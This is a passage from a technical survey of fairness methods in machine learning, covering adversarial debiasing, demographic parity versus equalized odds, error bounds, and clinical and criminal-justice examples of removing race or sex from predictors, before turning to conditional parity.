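Cerrato and colleagues consider this division of labour the one advantage that no other type of fairness method offers. For a single decision they prefer better-understood methods, because a neural network's representation is hard to interpret. They also report that many existing methods have serious trouble removing the information. Even perfect cleaning protects people only if the company has no other data about them, since a list of customers' first names would restore much of what the regulator removed. Cleaning also prevents harmless uses. A hospital that received records without any trace of sex couldn't consider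 it when estimating the risk of breast cancer.

### Keeping the attribute private

Edwards and Storkey intended their method for privacy as well as fairness, and used it to remove surnames from pictures of faces. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, extend the argument to a model's predictions. They study attribute inference attacks, in which someone who can see a model's outputs trains a second model to guess each person's race or sex. A model that predicts who is eligible for a mortgage could reveal customers' race in this way, even if race was never in its training data. The attacker's model has the same task as the adversary in adversarial debiasing, so if a good adversary can't guess race or sex from the predictions, the attacker shouldn't be able to either.

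A yes-or-no decision helps the attacker guess a person's group only if the two groups receive positive decisions at different rates. Equalized odds permits such differences, and in the hospital example they let the attacker guess correctly 57% of the time. The privacy argument therefore supports demographic parity, not equalized odds.

Aalmoes and colleagues tested adversarial debiasing and one other method on four datasets, covering income, criminal justice, health care and photographs of faces. They conclude that both methods protect the attribute, with no drawback beyond the usual loss of accuracy. The protection is narrow, though, because an attacker who also knows someone's occupation or address may still be able to infer the attribute from that information. Equalising the decisions also isn't enough if the company discloses scores whose distributions differ between groups. Aalmoes and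 colleagues also cite earlier work in which fairness training made it easier to discover whether a particular person's record was in the training data, so training that improves one kind of privacy can weaken another.

### Avoiding a list of legitimate factors

Anyone who wants to keep some group differences has to specify which ones. An employer would have to decide whether a career break, part-time work or a degree from a particular university may count, and each choice would be open to challenge. Full removal requires only a list of protected attributes, and under it an employer can't keep a convenient proxy by declaring it relevant.

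Hertweck and colleagues show how deeply people can disagree over such a list. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust if people aren't responsible for them. John Rawls's theory of justice permits some inequalities that come from unequal natural talent, provided that social class at birth doesn't influence them and institutions work to the greatest benefit of the worst off. Others hold that children whose parents read them bedtime stories gain no unjust advantage, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. People with these views would disagree about which differences in school results a university may take into account.

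But full removal doesn't avoid this dispute. Hertweck and colleagues point out that whether to require demographic parity depends on which group differences are unjust. Allowing no legitimate factors is the most restrictive position on that question. The rule's simplicity also makes it easy to abuse. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that demographic parity is particularly easy to game. A lender could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully from one group and at random from the other, then present the resulting defaults as evidence against the second group.

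### Full removal in recent systems

Researchers still design new systems to remove all dependence on the group. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that sets a different price for each customer. A neural network turns a customer's characteristics and friendships into a representation, and an adversary tries to predict the customer's gender from it. A separate penalty applies whenever the average prices for men and women differ. Chen, Qian and colleagues tested the system on profiles from the Slovak social network Pokec, with simulated purchases. The results for one of the two samples follow.

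| Fairness measures used in training | Average profit per customer | Gap between average prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.08 | 5.80 |
| Adversary only | 10.81 | 3.41 |
| Price penalty only | 10.85 | 0.34 |
| Both | 10.85 | 0.16 |

The combined system reduced the gap by 97% and profit by only 2%, but most of the reduction in the gap came from the simple penalty. The adversary alone closed less than half the gap.

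In the simulation, gender affects how much customers are willing to pay, but every customer costs the same to serve. Chen and colleagues cite regulation to justify equal average prices and don't discuss whether any difference between groups could be legitimate. This matters little here, because gender only helps the seller find out who will pay more. Insurance is a harder case because the expected cost of covering a customer can differ by sex, though a European ban on sex-based insurance prices applies even when it does.

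Three of the same researchers, Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), used a similar design for treatment decisions in *FairITR*, which requires that each treatment go to the same share of both groups. The adversary is trained to predict the protected attribute from the network's last hidden layer. One of their three datasets covers 19,435 stroke patients who received aspirin, heparin, both or neither. In that dataset, the protected attribute is whether the patient's country is among the 30 richest by income per person.

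They report that the fairness measures lowered the value of the treatment decisions by less than 1% on the stroke data and on a set of marketing emails. This is weak evidence that full removal does little to worsen treatment decisions in medicine, because the choice of method evidently made little difference to the stroke patients. Under each of the ten methods they compared, fair or not, an estimated 37% to 38% of these patients would have a good outcome, meaning that they would be alive and independent after six months.

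Chen and colleagues derive their criterion from a principle of equal access to social and economic opportunities, with American credit law as the example. But a drug is useful only to patients it helps, so if strokes in richer countries differed in type or severity, giving the drug to equal shares of patients in each group could mean worse treatment for some of them. The paper doesn't discuss whether the groups might need different treatments.

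Yesmin and Akter (2025), in *Toward Equitable Recovery*, trained a model to predict the economic damage from Bangladesh's 2022 floods in 87 subdistricts and used its predictions to rank them for aid. During training, an adversary tried to identify which of eleven districts each subdistrict belonged to from the model's representation. Yesmin and Akter say that the ranking reflects "genuine need rather than historical allocation patterns". But the model learned from an official damage assessment, and its training data didn't include past aid.

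The damage also differed greatly between districts. Sunamganj, where 94% of the land flooded, suffered $159.6 million of the $405.5 million total. The largest difference between districts' average predictions fell from $6.5 million to $3.8 million, which Yesmin and Akter count as a gain in fairness. But if the damage really differs, predictions that differ by district aren't a sign of bias. Yesmin and Akter acknowledge that the official assessment may undercount damage in remote areas, which would be a reason to correct those areas' figures, but they don't explain why predicted damage should be independent of district.

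The average error fell from $3.5 million to $2.9 million in the Haor wetlands and rose from $2.1 million to $2.9 million elsewhere. Yesmin and Akter call this "intentional redistribution". The test set contains only 17 subdistricts, and some of the figures are inconsistent. For example, average damage of $8.14 million in 87 subdistricts would come to $708 million, far more than the stated total.

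### What the position has to assume

One objection to full removal is that it discards information that makes predictions more accurate. Supporters of full removal answer that accuracy is the wrong goal if the records themselves are unjust. Yesmin and Akter similarly defend their model's lower overall accuracy by arguing that systematic bias matters more than random error.

The hospital example shows when this answer works. In the hospital's records, 300 of the 1,000 patients in group 1 and 100 of the 1,000 in group 2 have the disease. Suppose that 300 people in each group actually have it, and doctors missed 200 cases in group 2. A predictor that reproduces the records is 100% accurate when measured against them, but leaves 200 ill people untreated. A predictor that flags all 600 ill patients appears to be 90% accurate, solely because the records wrongly list the 200 missed cases as healthy.

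If the records are right, the same 600 flags include 200 healthy people. The hospital can't tell from the records alone whether they are right. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) emphasises, in a critique of Friedler and colleagues' model, that the construct space is unknowable. Supporters therefore need evidence of label bias from another source, such as a more reliable test given to a sample of patients from both groups.

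They also need the errors to be ones that equal totals can correct. If doctors missed cases in group 2 at random, the patients with the highest recorded risk are still those most likely to be ill, and a lower threshold for that group will find more of them. But if doctors mostly missed patients with unusual symptoms, a predictor trained on their diagnoses will associate those symptoms with low risk. Demographic parity would then make it flag more people in group 2, but often not the ones who are ill.

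Supporters who accept that the groups differ, but want to treat them as equal, can make their case even if the records are accurate. They have to show that the difference is unjust and that this decision is the right place to compensate for it. Hertweck and colleagues argue that the injustice of a difference doesn't settle whether demographic parity is appropriate. If poverty makes a disease more common in one group, the difference may well be unjust, but a hospital that treated equal shares of both groups would leave more of the poorer group's patients without treatment.

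## The case for keeping information that predicts the outcome

The main objection to full removal is that an input may reveal a person's group only because it reveals the outcome. Suppose a blood test in the hospital example detects a protein that most ill patients have and most healthy patients lack, and works equally well in both groups. Among ill patients, the result doesn't help predict group membership. But 300 of the 400 ill patients are in group 1, so a positive result still makes it more likely that a patient is in group 1. An adversary will use this to predict the group, and the predictor can prevent that only by relying less on the test or by treating the same result differently in the two groups.

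Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, raise this objection about medical imaging, where researchers often find that a model's representation reveals the patient's demographic group. They agree that models sometimes use group membership as a shortcut instead of using signs of disease. But a representation that contains only signs of disease will also reveal the group if the disease is more common in one group or looks different there. An adversary's success at predicting the group therefore doesn't show whether the model is using a shortcut.

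### The errors that demographic parity requires

When base rates differ, demographic parity forces even the best predictor to make a minimum number of errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this, and Parikh and colleagues also credit a 2019 paper by McNamara and colleagues. Let err_a be the share of group a that the predictor gets wrong:

err_a = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a).

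Each missed patient lowers the number flagged by one relative to the number who are ill, and each false alarm raises it by one. The two kinds of error can cancel out, so the difference between the share flagged and the base rate p_a is never larger than the error rate:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − p_a| ≤ err_a.

Under demographic parity the predictor flags the same share q of both groups. Adding the two inequalities gives

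err₁ + err₂ ≥ |q − p₁| + |q − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

The last step holds because the distance from p₁ to p₂ through q can't be shorter than the direct distance. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the gap in base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more.

The gap in the hospital example is 20 percentage points. The table shows the best possible results under demographic parity for a hospital that knows exactly who is ill.

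| Patients flagged in each group | Ill patients missed in group 1 | False alarms in group 2 | Error rate in group 1 | Error rate in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 300 | 0 | 200 | 0% | 20% |

Every row contains 200 errors. The hospital can choose only which group bears them and whether they are misses or false alarms. The bound counts both kinds equally, although a hospital might not. If the treatment is cheap and safe, flagging 300 patients in each group may be acceptable, since everyone who is ill gets treated. But a hospital with 400 courses of treatment, exactly enough for its ill patients, can't treat all 600 people flagged. Under parity, it would have to give 100 courses to healthy people in group 2 while 100 ill people in group 1 went without.

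The bound also does not depend on the sizes of the groups. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall accuracy can hide large errors in a small group. If group 2 had only 100 patients, 10 of them ill, the most accurate predictor under parity would flag 30% of each group. It would make 20 mistakes among 1,100 patients, an error rate below 2%, but all 20 would be in group 2, where it would be wrong about one person in five.

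Removing only part of the group information relaxes the bound. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the bound for representations, which subtracts a measure of how much the two groups' representations differ. That measure equals the best possible adversary's score on Madras and colleagues' scale, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. If the best adversary scores 0.05 in the hospital example, the error rates must still add up to at least 15%. For equalized odds, the minimum is zero because a perfect predictor satisfies that criterion.

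The bound matters less for predictors that already make many mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' census experiment, the ordinary predictor misclassified 7.1% of women and 17.4% of men. These rates add up to 24.5%, more than the gap of about 19 points between the base rates. The bound therefore doesn't prove that parity would have made this predictor any worse, and the actual loss has to be measured.

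### Why features can't hide the group completely and stay useful

A second result concerns features, meaning any quantities a model computes from the inputs, including a representation. Two requirements seem reasonable for fair features. The features should be independent of the group overall, so that every predictor built on them satisfies demographic parity. They should also be independent of the group among people with the same outcome, so that every such predictor satisfies equalized odds. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that features meeting both requirements contain no information about the outcome if the base rates differ between groups.

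The proof takes a few lines. Let r₁(z) be the probability that an ill person's features Z take the value z, and r₀(z) the probability for a healthy person. By the second requirement, these are the same in both groups. Group a consists of a share p_a of ill people and a share 1 − p_a of healthy people, so

P(Z = z | A = a) = p_a r₁(z) + (1 − p_a) r₀(z).

Subtracting this expression for group 2 from the one for group 1 gives

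P(Z = z | A = 1) − P(Z = z | A = 2) = (p₁ − p₂)(r₁(z) − r₀(z)).

The first requirement makes the left side zero for every z. Since p₁ and p₂ differ, r₁(z) must equal r₀(z). Every value of the features is then equally common among the ill and the healthy, so the features can't help tell them apart.

The blood test already meets the second requirement, because it works equally well in both groups. Full removal must therefore either destroy its signal or make the same result count differently depending on the patient's group.

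Many developers want only demographic parity or only equalized odds, so Matsui Smola and Smola overstate their result when they conclude that their theorem "closes the door on fair feature learning as usually posed". In Zhang and colleagues' artificial example, the debiased predictor satisfied demographic parity and was still informative. A developer who wants only equalized odds can also keep useful features.

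The theorem has an approximate version for features that hide the group only partly. For a yes-or-no prediction it becomes

TPR − FPR ≤ (d + e) / |p₁ − p₂|,

where d is the difference between the shares flagged in the two groups, and e is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. The left side measures how well the predictor separates ill from healthy patients in either group. The imperfect hospital predictor, which flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, is exactly at the limit: the left side is 0.7, and the right side is 0.14/0.2 = 0.7. To halve the gap in shares flagged while keeping its error rates equal, the hospital would have to give up half of this separation. It could do so by flagging nobody in a randomly chosen half of the patients, which would cut the true positive rate to 40% and the false positive rate to 5%.

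The limit is much looser when the base rates are close. In the chest X-ray data mentioned earlier, the base rates are 41% for men and 40% for women. A predictor as good as the hospital's would then need a total discrepancy, d + e, of only 0.7 percentage points. The conflict is serious only where recorded outcomes differ substantially between groups. Supporters of full removal also have the most reason to ask whether the records are right in these cases.

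### Cases in which leaving out sex or race did harm

Leaving the protected attribute out of a model while keeping the inputs correlated with it is a milder step than adversarial debiasing, but it can still make risk scores misleading. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, examined COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used by courts, in Broward County, Florida. Its scores ignore the defendant's sex, but women there reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. Among defendants with a score of seven, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who detained everyone above a given score would therefore detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk.

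A 2016 study of 14,310 federal offenders by Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, found a similar pattern. Federal probation officers use a tool that omits sex to decide who needs the most intensive services and supervision. Of the people rated a moderate risk, 37% of the women and 52% of the men were arrested again. Adding race to the tool would have done little to improve its predictions, because black and white offenders with the same score had about the same chance of a new arrest. If police are less likely to arrest a woman than a man for the same conduct, part of the difference between the sexes comes from policing.

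Adversarial debiasing for demographic parity would have made the federal tool overestimate women's risk even more. Women scored slightly lower than men on the tool, entirely because they had shorter criminal records, and the adversary would have pushed the predictor to remove this difference too.

Leaving race out of a medical algorithm can do harm when another input is less reliable for one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. A family history of the disease is normally a warning sign, but black participants were less likely to report one, even though they developed the cancer more often. White participants who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer within ten years as white participants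 who reported none. Among black participants, a reported family history made no detectable difference, presumably because many who reported none had one without knowing it.

A model without race has to treat family history the same way for everyone. In Zink and colleagues' study, such a model underestimated black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. When they added race and let the effect of family history vary with it, black participants went from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk. The AUC for black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611, because it measures how well the model ranks people within that group. The benefit came mainly from comparing black and white participants correctly. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that including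 race and ethnicity improved predictions for minority patients in a study of 4,230 people who had already had the disease.

*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects in data on 931,186 women who had screening mammograms. The study's model helps doctors decide who needs more frequent screening or extra scans. Without race, it predicted only 61% of the advanced cancers that occurred among black women screened annually, and 28% more than occurred among Asian women. The model classified 75.3% of the black women who developed advanced cancer as at intermediate or high risk when it included race, and 47.5% when it did not.

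Including race also had a drawback for black women, since it put 58.5% of them in the two higher risk categories, compared with 24.1% without it. Most of these women would never develop advanced cancer, and extra screening leads to false alarms and unnecessary biopsies. But even the model without race placed a larger share of black women in those categories than of Asian women (10.2%) or white women (18.9%), because of other risk factors. Training it for demographic parity would remove these remaining differences.

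### How much the decisions change

A worse prediction harms a patient only if it leads to a worse decision. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) examined this for three diseases in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*. They took established risk models that include race and averaged over race to get predictions without it. The new predictions were badly calibrated across racial groups, yet nearly everyone received the same recommendation as with race included.

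| | Cardiovascular disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the same recommendation either way | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra net benefit from including race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

One unit of benefit is the value of intervening for one person who has or would develop the disease. The gains are small partly because people whose recommendation changes are usually close to the threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of treatment nearly balance. For example, doctors recommend statins when the risk of cardiovascular disease is above 7.5%. If a model wrongly puts a patient with a risk of 8.5% below the threshold, the expected loss is 0.085 − 0.075 = 0.01 units.

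This explains why the breast cancer results of Kerlikowske and colleagues look much more serious. Kerlikowske and colleagues count the women who move from one risk category to another but don't estimate how much each woman loses. The calculation by Coots and colleagues is limited by its assumption that the models with race are accurate. Coots and colleagues also found that race matters more when treatment is scarce and the threshold is far from the point where benefits and costs balance. If only people with a risk above 12% could have statins, black patients would gain 533 units per 10,000 without race in the model and about 80 more with it.

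Small gains may not justify including race, which can encourage the belief that racial differences in health are biological. Doctors have largely stopped using race to estimate kidney function, partly out of concern that it could give black patients lower priority for transplants. In the Undark opinion piece *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor welcomes a similar change in heart disease guidelines and describes the awkwardness of having to guess a patient's race or ask about it.

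Better inputs can sometimes replace the attribute. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines UTICalc, which helps doctors decide whether a feverish young child needs a catheter to test for a urinary infection. In 2022 its developers replaced race with the child's previous infections and how long the fever had lasted. Among 112 black children, 27 newly qualified for the test and 7 no longer did. Among 180 other children, 8 newly qualified and 35 no longer did. Infected children's chances of detection became more equal between the groups, and the expected benefit to patients did not change significantly. A sample this small could miss a modest gain or loss, but the case shows that an attribute can be useful only because a better measurement is missing.

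The PREVENT calculator for heart disease also omits race. According to *Exploring the Complexity of Considering Race in the Practice of Medicine*, it uses the patient's zip code to estimate social deprivation. Because neighbourhoods in the United States differ in racial composition, the zip code is a proxy for race, and an adversary would push the predictor to give it no weight or cancel its effect. A doctor can therefore favour leaving race out of a calculator and still oppose removing all the information that predicts race.

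### Accurate predictions and an open decision rule

Corbett-Davies and Goel propose separating the prediction from the decision. The developer estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible, using sex or race if they improve the estimate. The decision-maker then chooses a threshold and applies it to everyone. If treating an ill patient is worth five times the cost of treatment, it is worth treating anyone with a risk above 20%, whatever their group. Similarly, if preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, a judge should detain defendants who have at least a 50% chance of committing one.

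Such a rule can violate equalized odds as well as demographic parity. Suppose the best available test divides the hospital's patients into those with a 50% risk and those with none. If 300 people in group 1 and 100 in group 2 are ill, the test must place 600 people from group 1 and 200 from group 2 in the 50% category. The hospital treats everyone in that category, including 300 of the 700 healthy people in group 1 (43%) but only 100 of the 900 in group 2 (11%), although every treated patient had the same risk. To equalise these rates, it would have to turn away people with a 50% risk or treat people with none. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are an expected result of accurate predictions when the groups' risks differ, and so are poor evidence of discrimination.

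Parikh and colleagues describe a related problem for representations. If the ill patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, a representation that looks the same for ill patients in both groups must omit some of the difference in severity. Enforcing equalized odds can therefore also remove information that a doctor needs.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's proposal requires more than calibration. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, a bank can produce scores that are calibrated by race using only applicants' neighbourhoods. Such scores would still let the bank refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in high-risk areas.

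A decision-maker who wants more equal results can still adjust the decision rule. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a preference for equity should change how people use a prediction but not the prediction itself. In their example of college admissions, including race in the predictor increased both equity and efficiency. If a college wants to admit a certain number of students from a disadvantaged group, an accurate predictor helps it identify the strongest applicants in that group. Even a hospital committed to demographic parity would want an accurate ranking within each group, so that the 200 patients it flags in each are the ones most likely to be ill.

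In Zhang and colleagues' artificial example, adversarial debiasing amounts to setting a different threshold for each group without stating it. The debiased predictor, σ(0.6u − 0.6A + 0.6), ranks people within each group by the measurement u, just as the ordinary predictor, σ(0.7u + 0.7A), does. An organisation that accepts everyone with a debiased score above 50% accepts people in group 0 if u is above −1 and people in group 1 if u is above 0. On the ordinary predictor's scale, these thresholds are 33% and 67%. Applying them openly to the ordinary predictor would select the same people, 76% of each group, but everyone could see how much the rule favours group 0 and argue about whether that is justified.

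Even if the law allows separate thresholds, they have a practical drawback because the decision-maker must know each person's group to apply them. An adversarially trained predictor may need that information only during training.

### Accurate predictions of unjust outcomes

Supporters of full removal can reply that accurately predicting an unjust outcome may entrench it. Suppose banks refused for decades to lend in a certain neighbourhood, so families there have few savings and often default after losing a job. A predictor might estimate their risk perfectly. But if banks then refuse them loans, the families still can't build up savings, and banks can use the next set of records to justify refusing them again, however accurate the predictor is.

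Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold isn't always best. A bank might set different lending standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth over time, and a university might set different admission standards because all students benefit from a diverse student body. Mistakes may also do more harm in one group than in another. They would make all of these adjustments in the decision rule. With an undistorted estimate of default risk, a bank can decide, rather than guess, how many extra defaults to accept for the sake of equality and which families are most likely to struggle and should be offered smaller loans.

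This answer depends on accurate records. Black and white people who commit the same offence don't face the same chance of arrest, particularly for minor drug crimes, so a model that accurately predicts arrests can overstate black defendants' risk of offending. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution, though they suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where they expect less bias. Adding race could make this problem worse by letting the model learn the difference in policing more precisely. Zink and colleagues warn that their results for colorectal cancer may not apply to models trained on biased outcomes.

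The proposal also depends on decision-makers wanting to pursue equality. A lender that cares only about profit will use an accurate predictor to maximise profit, and the developer may be unable to prevent this. Full removal gives some protection against such users. A hospital that trains its own predictor and decides whom to treat needs less of that protection, and removing useful information harms its patients.

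## The case for removing only what legitimate factors do not explain

The third position allows decisions to differ between groups if a legitimate factor explains the difference. A legitimate factor is a variable whose influence people accept even though it is correlated with the protected attribute. The usual example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, where men were admitted at a higher rate than women overall but not in most of the large departments.

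### The Berkeley admissions case

Berkeley admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. In 1975 Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined the departments separately and found no general pattern of favouring men. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* gives the figures for the six largest departments.

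| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. They did worse overall because they mostly applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted over 60% of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. The University of Pennsylvania page also gives an average of the departments' rates for each sex, weighted by each department's total number of applicants. It is 39% for men and 43% for women. Almost all of this advantage for women comes from department A, where only 108 women applied, so it isn't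 evidence of a general preference for women.

An artificial example with two departments shows how an adversary handles such data. Department 1 admits 60% of its applicants and department 2 admits 20%, regardless of sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Apply to department 1 | 800 | 200 |
| Apply to department 2 | 200 | 800 |
| Admitted to department 1 | 480 | 120 |
| Admitted to department 2 | 40 | 160 |
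| Admitted overall | 52% | 28% |

An adversary that receives only the decision can guess "man" for everyone admitted and "woman" for everyone rejected. These guesses are correct for 1,240 of the 2,000 applicants, or 62%, so the adversary will push a predictor trained on these decisions away from them. An adversary that also receives the department can guess "man" for department 1 and "woman" for department 2, and be correct 80% of the time. The decision doesn't improve these guesses, because men make up 80% of the applicants to department 1, 80% of those it admits and 80% of those it rejects. This adversary therefore will not push the predictor away from the decisions.

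Demographic parity would require the university to admit 40% of each sex. If each department keeps its number of places, the only way to do this is for department 1 to admit all 200 women and half of the men, and for department 2 to admit a quarter of the women and no men. The university could avoid this unequal treatment by moving places until both departments admitted 40% of their applicants. Demographic parity may therefore be a sensible requirement for a university that decides how many places each department gets, but not for a department that can only choose among its own applicants.

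### Conditional parity

The criterion that the two departments satisfy is **conditional parity**, which requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same legitimate factors L:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = 2),

for every value l that occurs in both groups. Faisal Kamiran and colleagues proposed the idea in 2013. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*, point out that two familiar criteria are special cases. If L is empty, everyone belongs to the same comparison group and the formula becomes demographic parity. If L is the recorded outcome Y, it becomes equalized odds.

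Demographic parity and conditional parity can each hold without the other. The two departments satisfy only conditional parity. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical lender that satisfies only demographic parity.

| Income | Share of male applicants | Men approved | Share of female applicants | Women approved |
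|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Low | 60% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

At every income level, men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to get a loan. The overall rates are equal only because the women who apply have higher incomes. An adversary that received only the decision would not detect this gap.

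The simplest way to satisfy conditional parity is to give the predictor only the legitimate factors. Ghassemi and colleagues tried this and found that predictions became much worse. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, give a practical reason to use other inputs too. If 60% of applicants pass an employer's coding test but the employer can interview only 10%, it needs another way to choose among those who passed. Conditional parity lets the employer use reference letters, for instance, as long as they don't favour one group among people with the same test score.

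A legitimate factor may result from discrimination. Xu and colleagues treat occupation as legitimate when they predict income in the Adult census data. If employers kept women out of better-paid occupations, a predictor that satisfies conditional parity given occupation will reproduce the whole effect of that exclusion. Xu and colleagues also treat the severity of the charge as legitimate in the COMPAS data, although a defendant's race may influence which charge a prosecutor brings. Earlier schooling or discouraging advice may also have affected which departments women applied to at Berkeley.

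Supporters can answer that a factor distorted in this way isn't legitimate and should be left out of L. But discrimination may have affected almost every factor to some degree, and a developer who leaves them all out ends up requiring demographic parity. If L instead contains every input, any predictor that doesn't receive the protected attribute satisfies conditional parity. The third position therefore covers everything between the first two, and what it requires in practice depends on the choice of L, which is partly a legal question.

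### Giving the adversary the legitimate factors

To aim for conditional parity, a developer can give the adversary L as well as the prediction. Zhang and colleagues already do this for equalized odds, with Y in the place of L. The entropy argument for their method carries over. An adversary that knows only L can achieve a loss of H(A | L), and adding the prediction can only lower this:

H(A | Ŷ, L) ≤ H(A | L).

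The two sides are equal exactly when conditional parity holds. The predictor can't change the right-hand side, because it doesn't affect who applies to which department. Against an optimal adversary, it can at most raise the left-hand side to equal the right.

In the two-department example, the adversary's lowest achievable loss is 0.693 with no inputs and 0.663 with the decision as its only input. With the department as an input, it is 0.500, whether or not the decision is also included.

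Ghassemi and colleagues are more cautious about this method. They note that conditional parity holds if Ŷ and L together are independent of A. This can't happen when L is correlated with A, since the adversary can always use L to predict A, but they conclude that training may still encourage conditional parity. The entropy argument gives a firmer reason to expect this, because it only requires that the adversary do no better than it would with L alone. A developer should therefore compare the adversary's loss with that of a second model that receives only L, rather than with the loss from random guessing.

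The argument still requires an adversary that can detect any dependence. Suppose department 1 favours men and department 2 favours women. An adversary that gives an admission the same weight in both departments may detect almost no dependence, because the two effects largely cancel, so it must be able to weight the decision differently in each department. It also needs a term for L alone, since the lack of one for Y may have contributed to the drift towards demographic parity in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

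Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Sleep Stages from Radio Signals*, used a similar argument for a medical device that identifies a sleeper's stage of sleep from radio waves reflected off the body. To make it work for new people in new bedrooms, they wanted a representation that didn't depend on the person or the room. But people differ in how much time they spend in each stage, so an adversary that received only the representation would also have removed information about sleep. They therefore gave the adversary the predicted probabilities of the four stages as well.

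They proved that if all the networks are flexible enough and training reaches the optimum, the representation keeps everything that helps predict the stage and reveals nothing about the person beyond what the stage probabilities reveal. Their model was right 79.8% of the time, against 64% for the best earlier radio-based system, though the whole design contributed to this improvement, not just the adversary.

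There is no loss of accuracy in that proof because the adversary receives the best possible prediction of the outcome, so the representation is allowed to contain any group information that follows from the prediction. This is close to the second position. The guarantee doesn't hold when department is the legitimate factor. If test scores predict success and differ between men and women within a department, conditional parity will make the predictions less accurate.

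Ghassemi and colleagues tested the method with L as an extra input on data about incomes, drug use, law students and crime in American communities. On the first three datasets, it predicted poorly and left large conditional disparities. On the crime data, it reduced the disparities slightly. These results are limited evidence against the method, because Ghassemi and colleagues treat it as having no setting for the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but α in Zhang and colleagues' update rule controls that trade-off.

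Ghassemi and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no adversary. For each value of the legitimate factors L, one version measures how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's, and adds the average distance to the predictor's loss. This and a related measure generally gave better combinations of accuracy and conditional parity than the other methods they tried.

### A regulariser that balances the groups

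Xu and colleagues remove the correlation between L and A by weighting people. Each person's weight is the share of people with the same L who belong to the other group. In department 1 of the example, where 80% of the applicants are men, each man has a weight of 0.2 and each woman a weight of 0.8. The 800 men and the 200 women then have the same total weight, 160. Men and women also have equal total weights in department 2, so knowing the department no longer helps the adversary guess an applicant's sex.

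The adversary receives a person's representation Z and legitimate factors L, and produces a number h(Z, L) between 0 and 1, which should be high for group 1 and low for group 2. Its score is

Q(h) = E[1(A = 1) P(A = 2 | L) h(Z, L)] − E[1(A = 2) P(A = 1 | L) h(Z, L)],

where 1(A = 1) equals 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else. Xu and colleagues proved that Q is zero for every possible h exactly when the representation is independent of the group given L. Any predictor that uses only such a representation satisfies conditional parity. They call the highest score that any adversary can achieve a regulariser, which is a general term for a penalty added to a model's loss. Training takes the following steps.

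1. Estimate the share of each group at each value of L, by counting or, if L is continuous, by regression.
2. On a batch of records, update the representation and the predictor once to lower the prediction loss plus λQ, while the adversary stays fixed.
3. Update the adversary several times to raise Q, while the rest of the network stays fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
5. Freeze the representation and train the predictor further, until its accuracy on separate validation data has not improved for 20 rounds.

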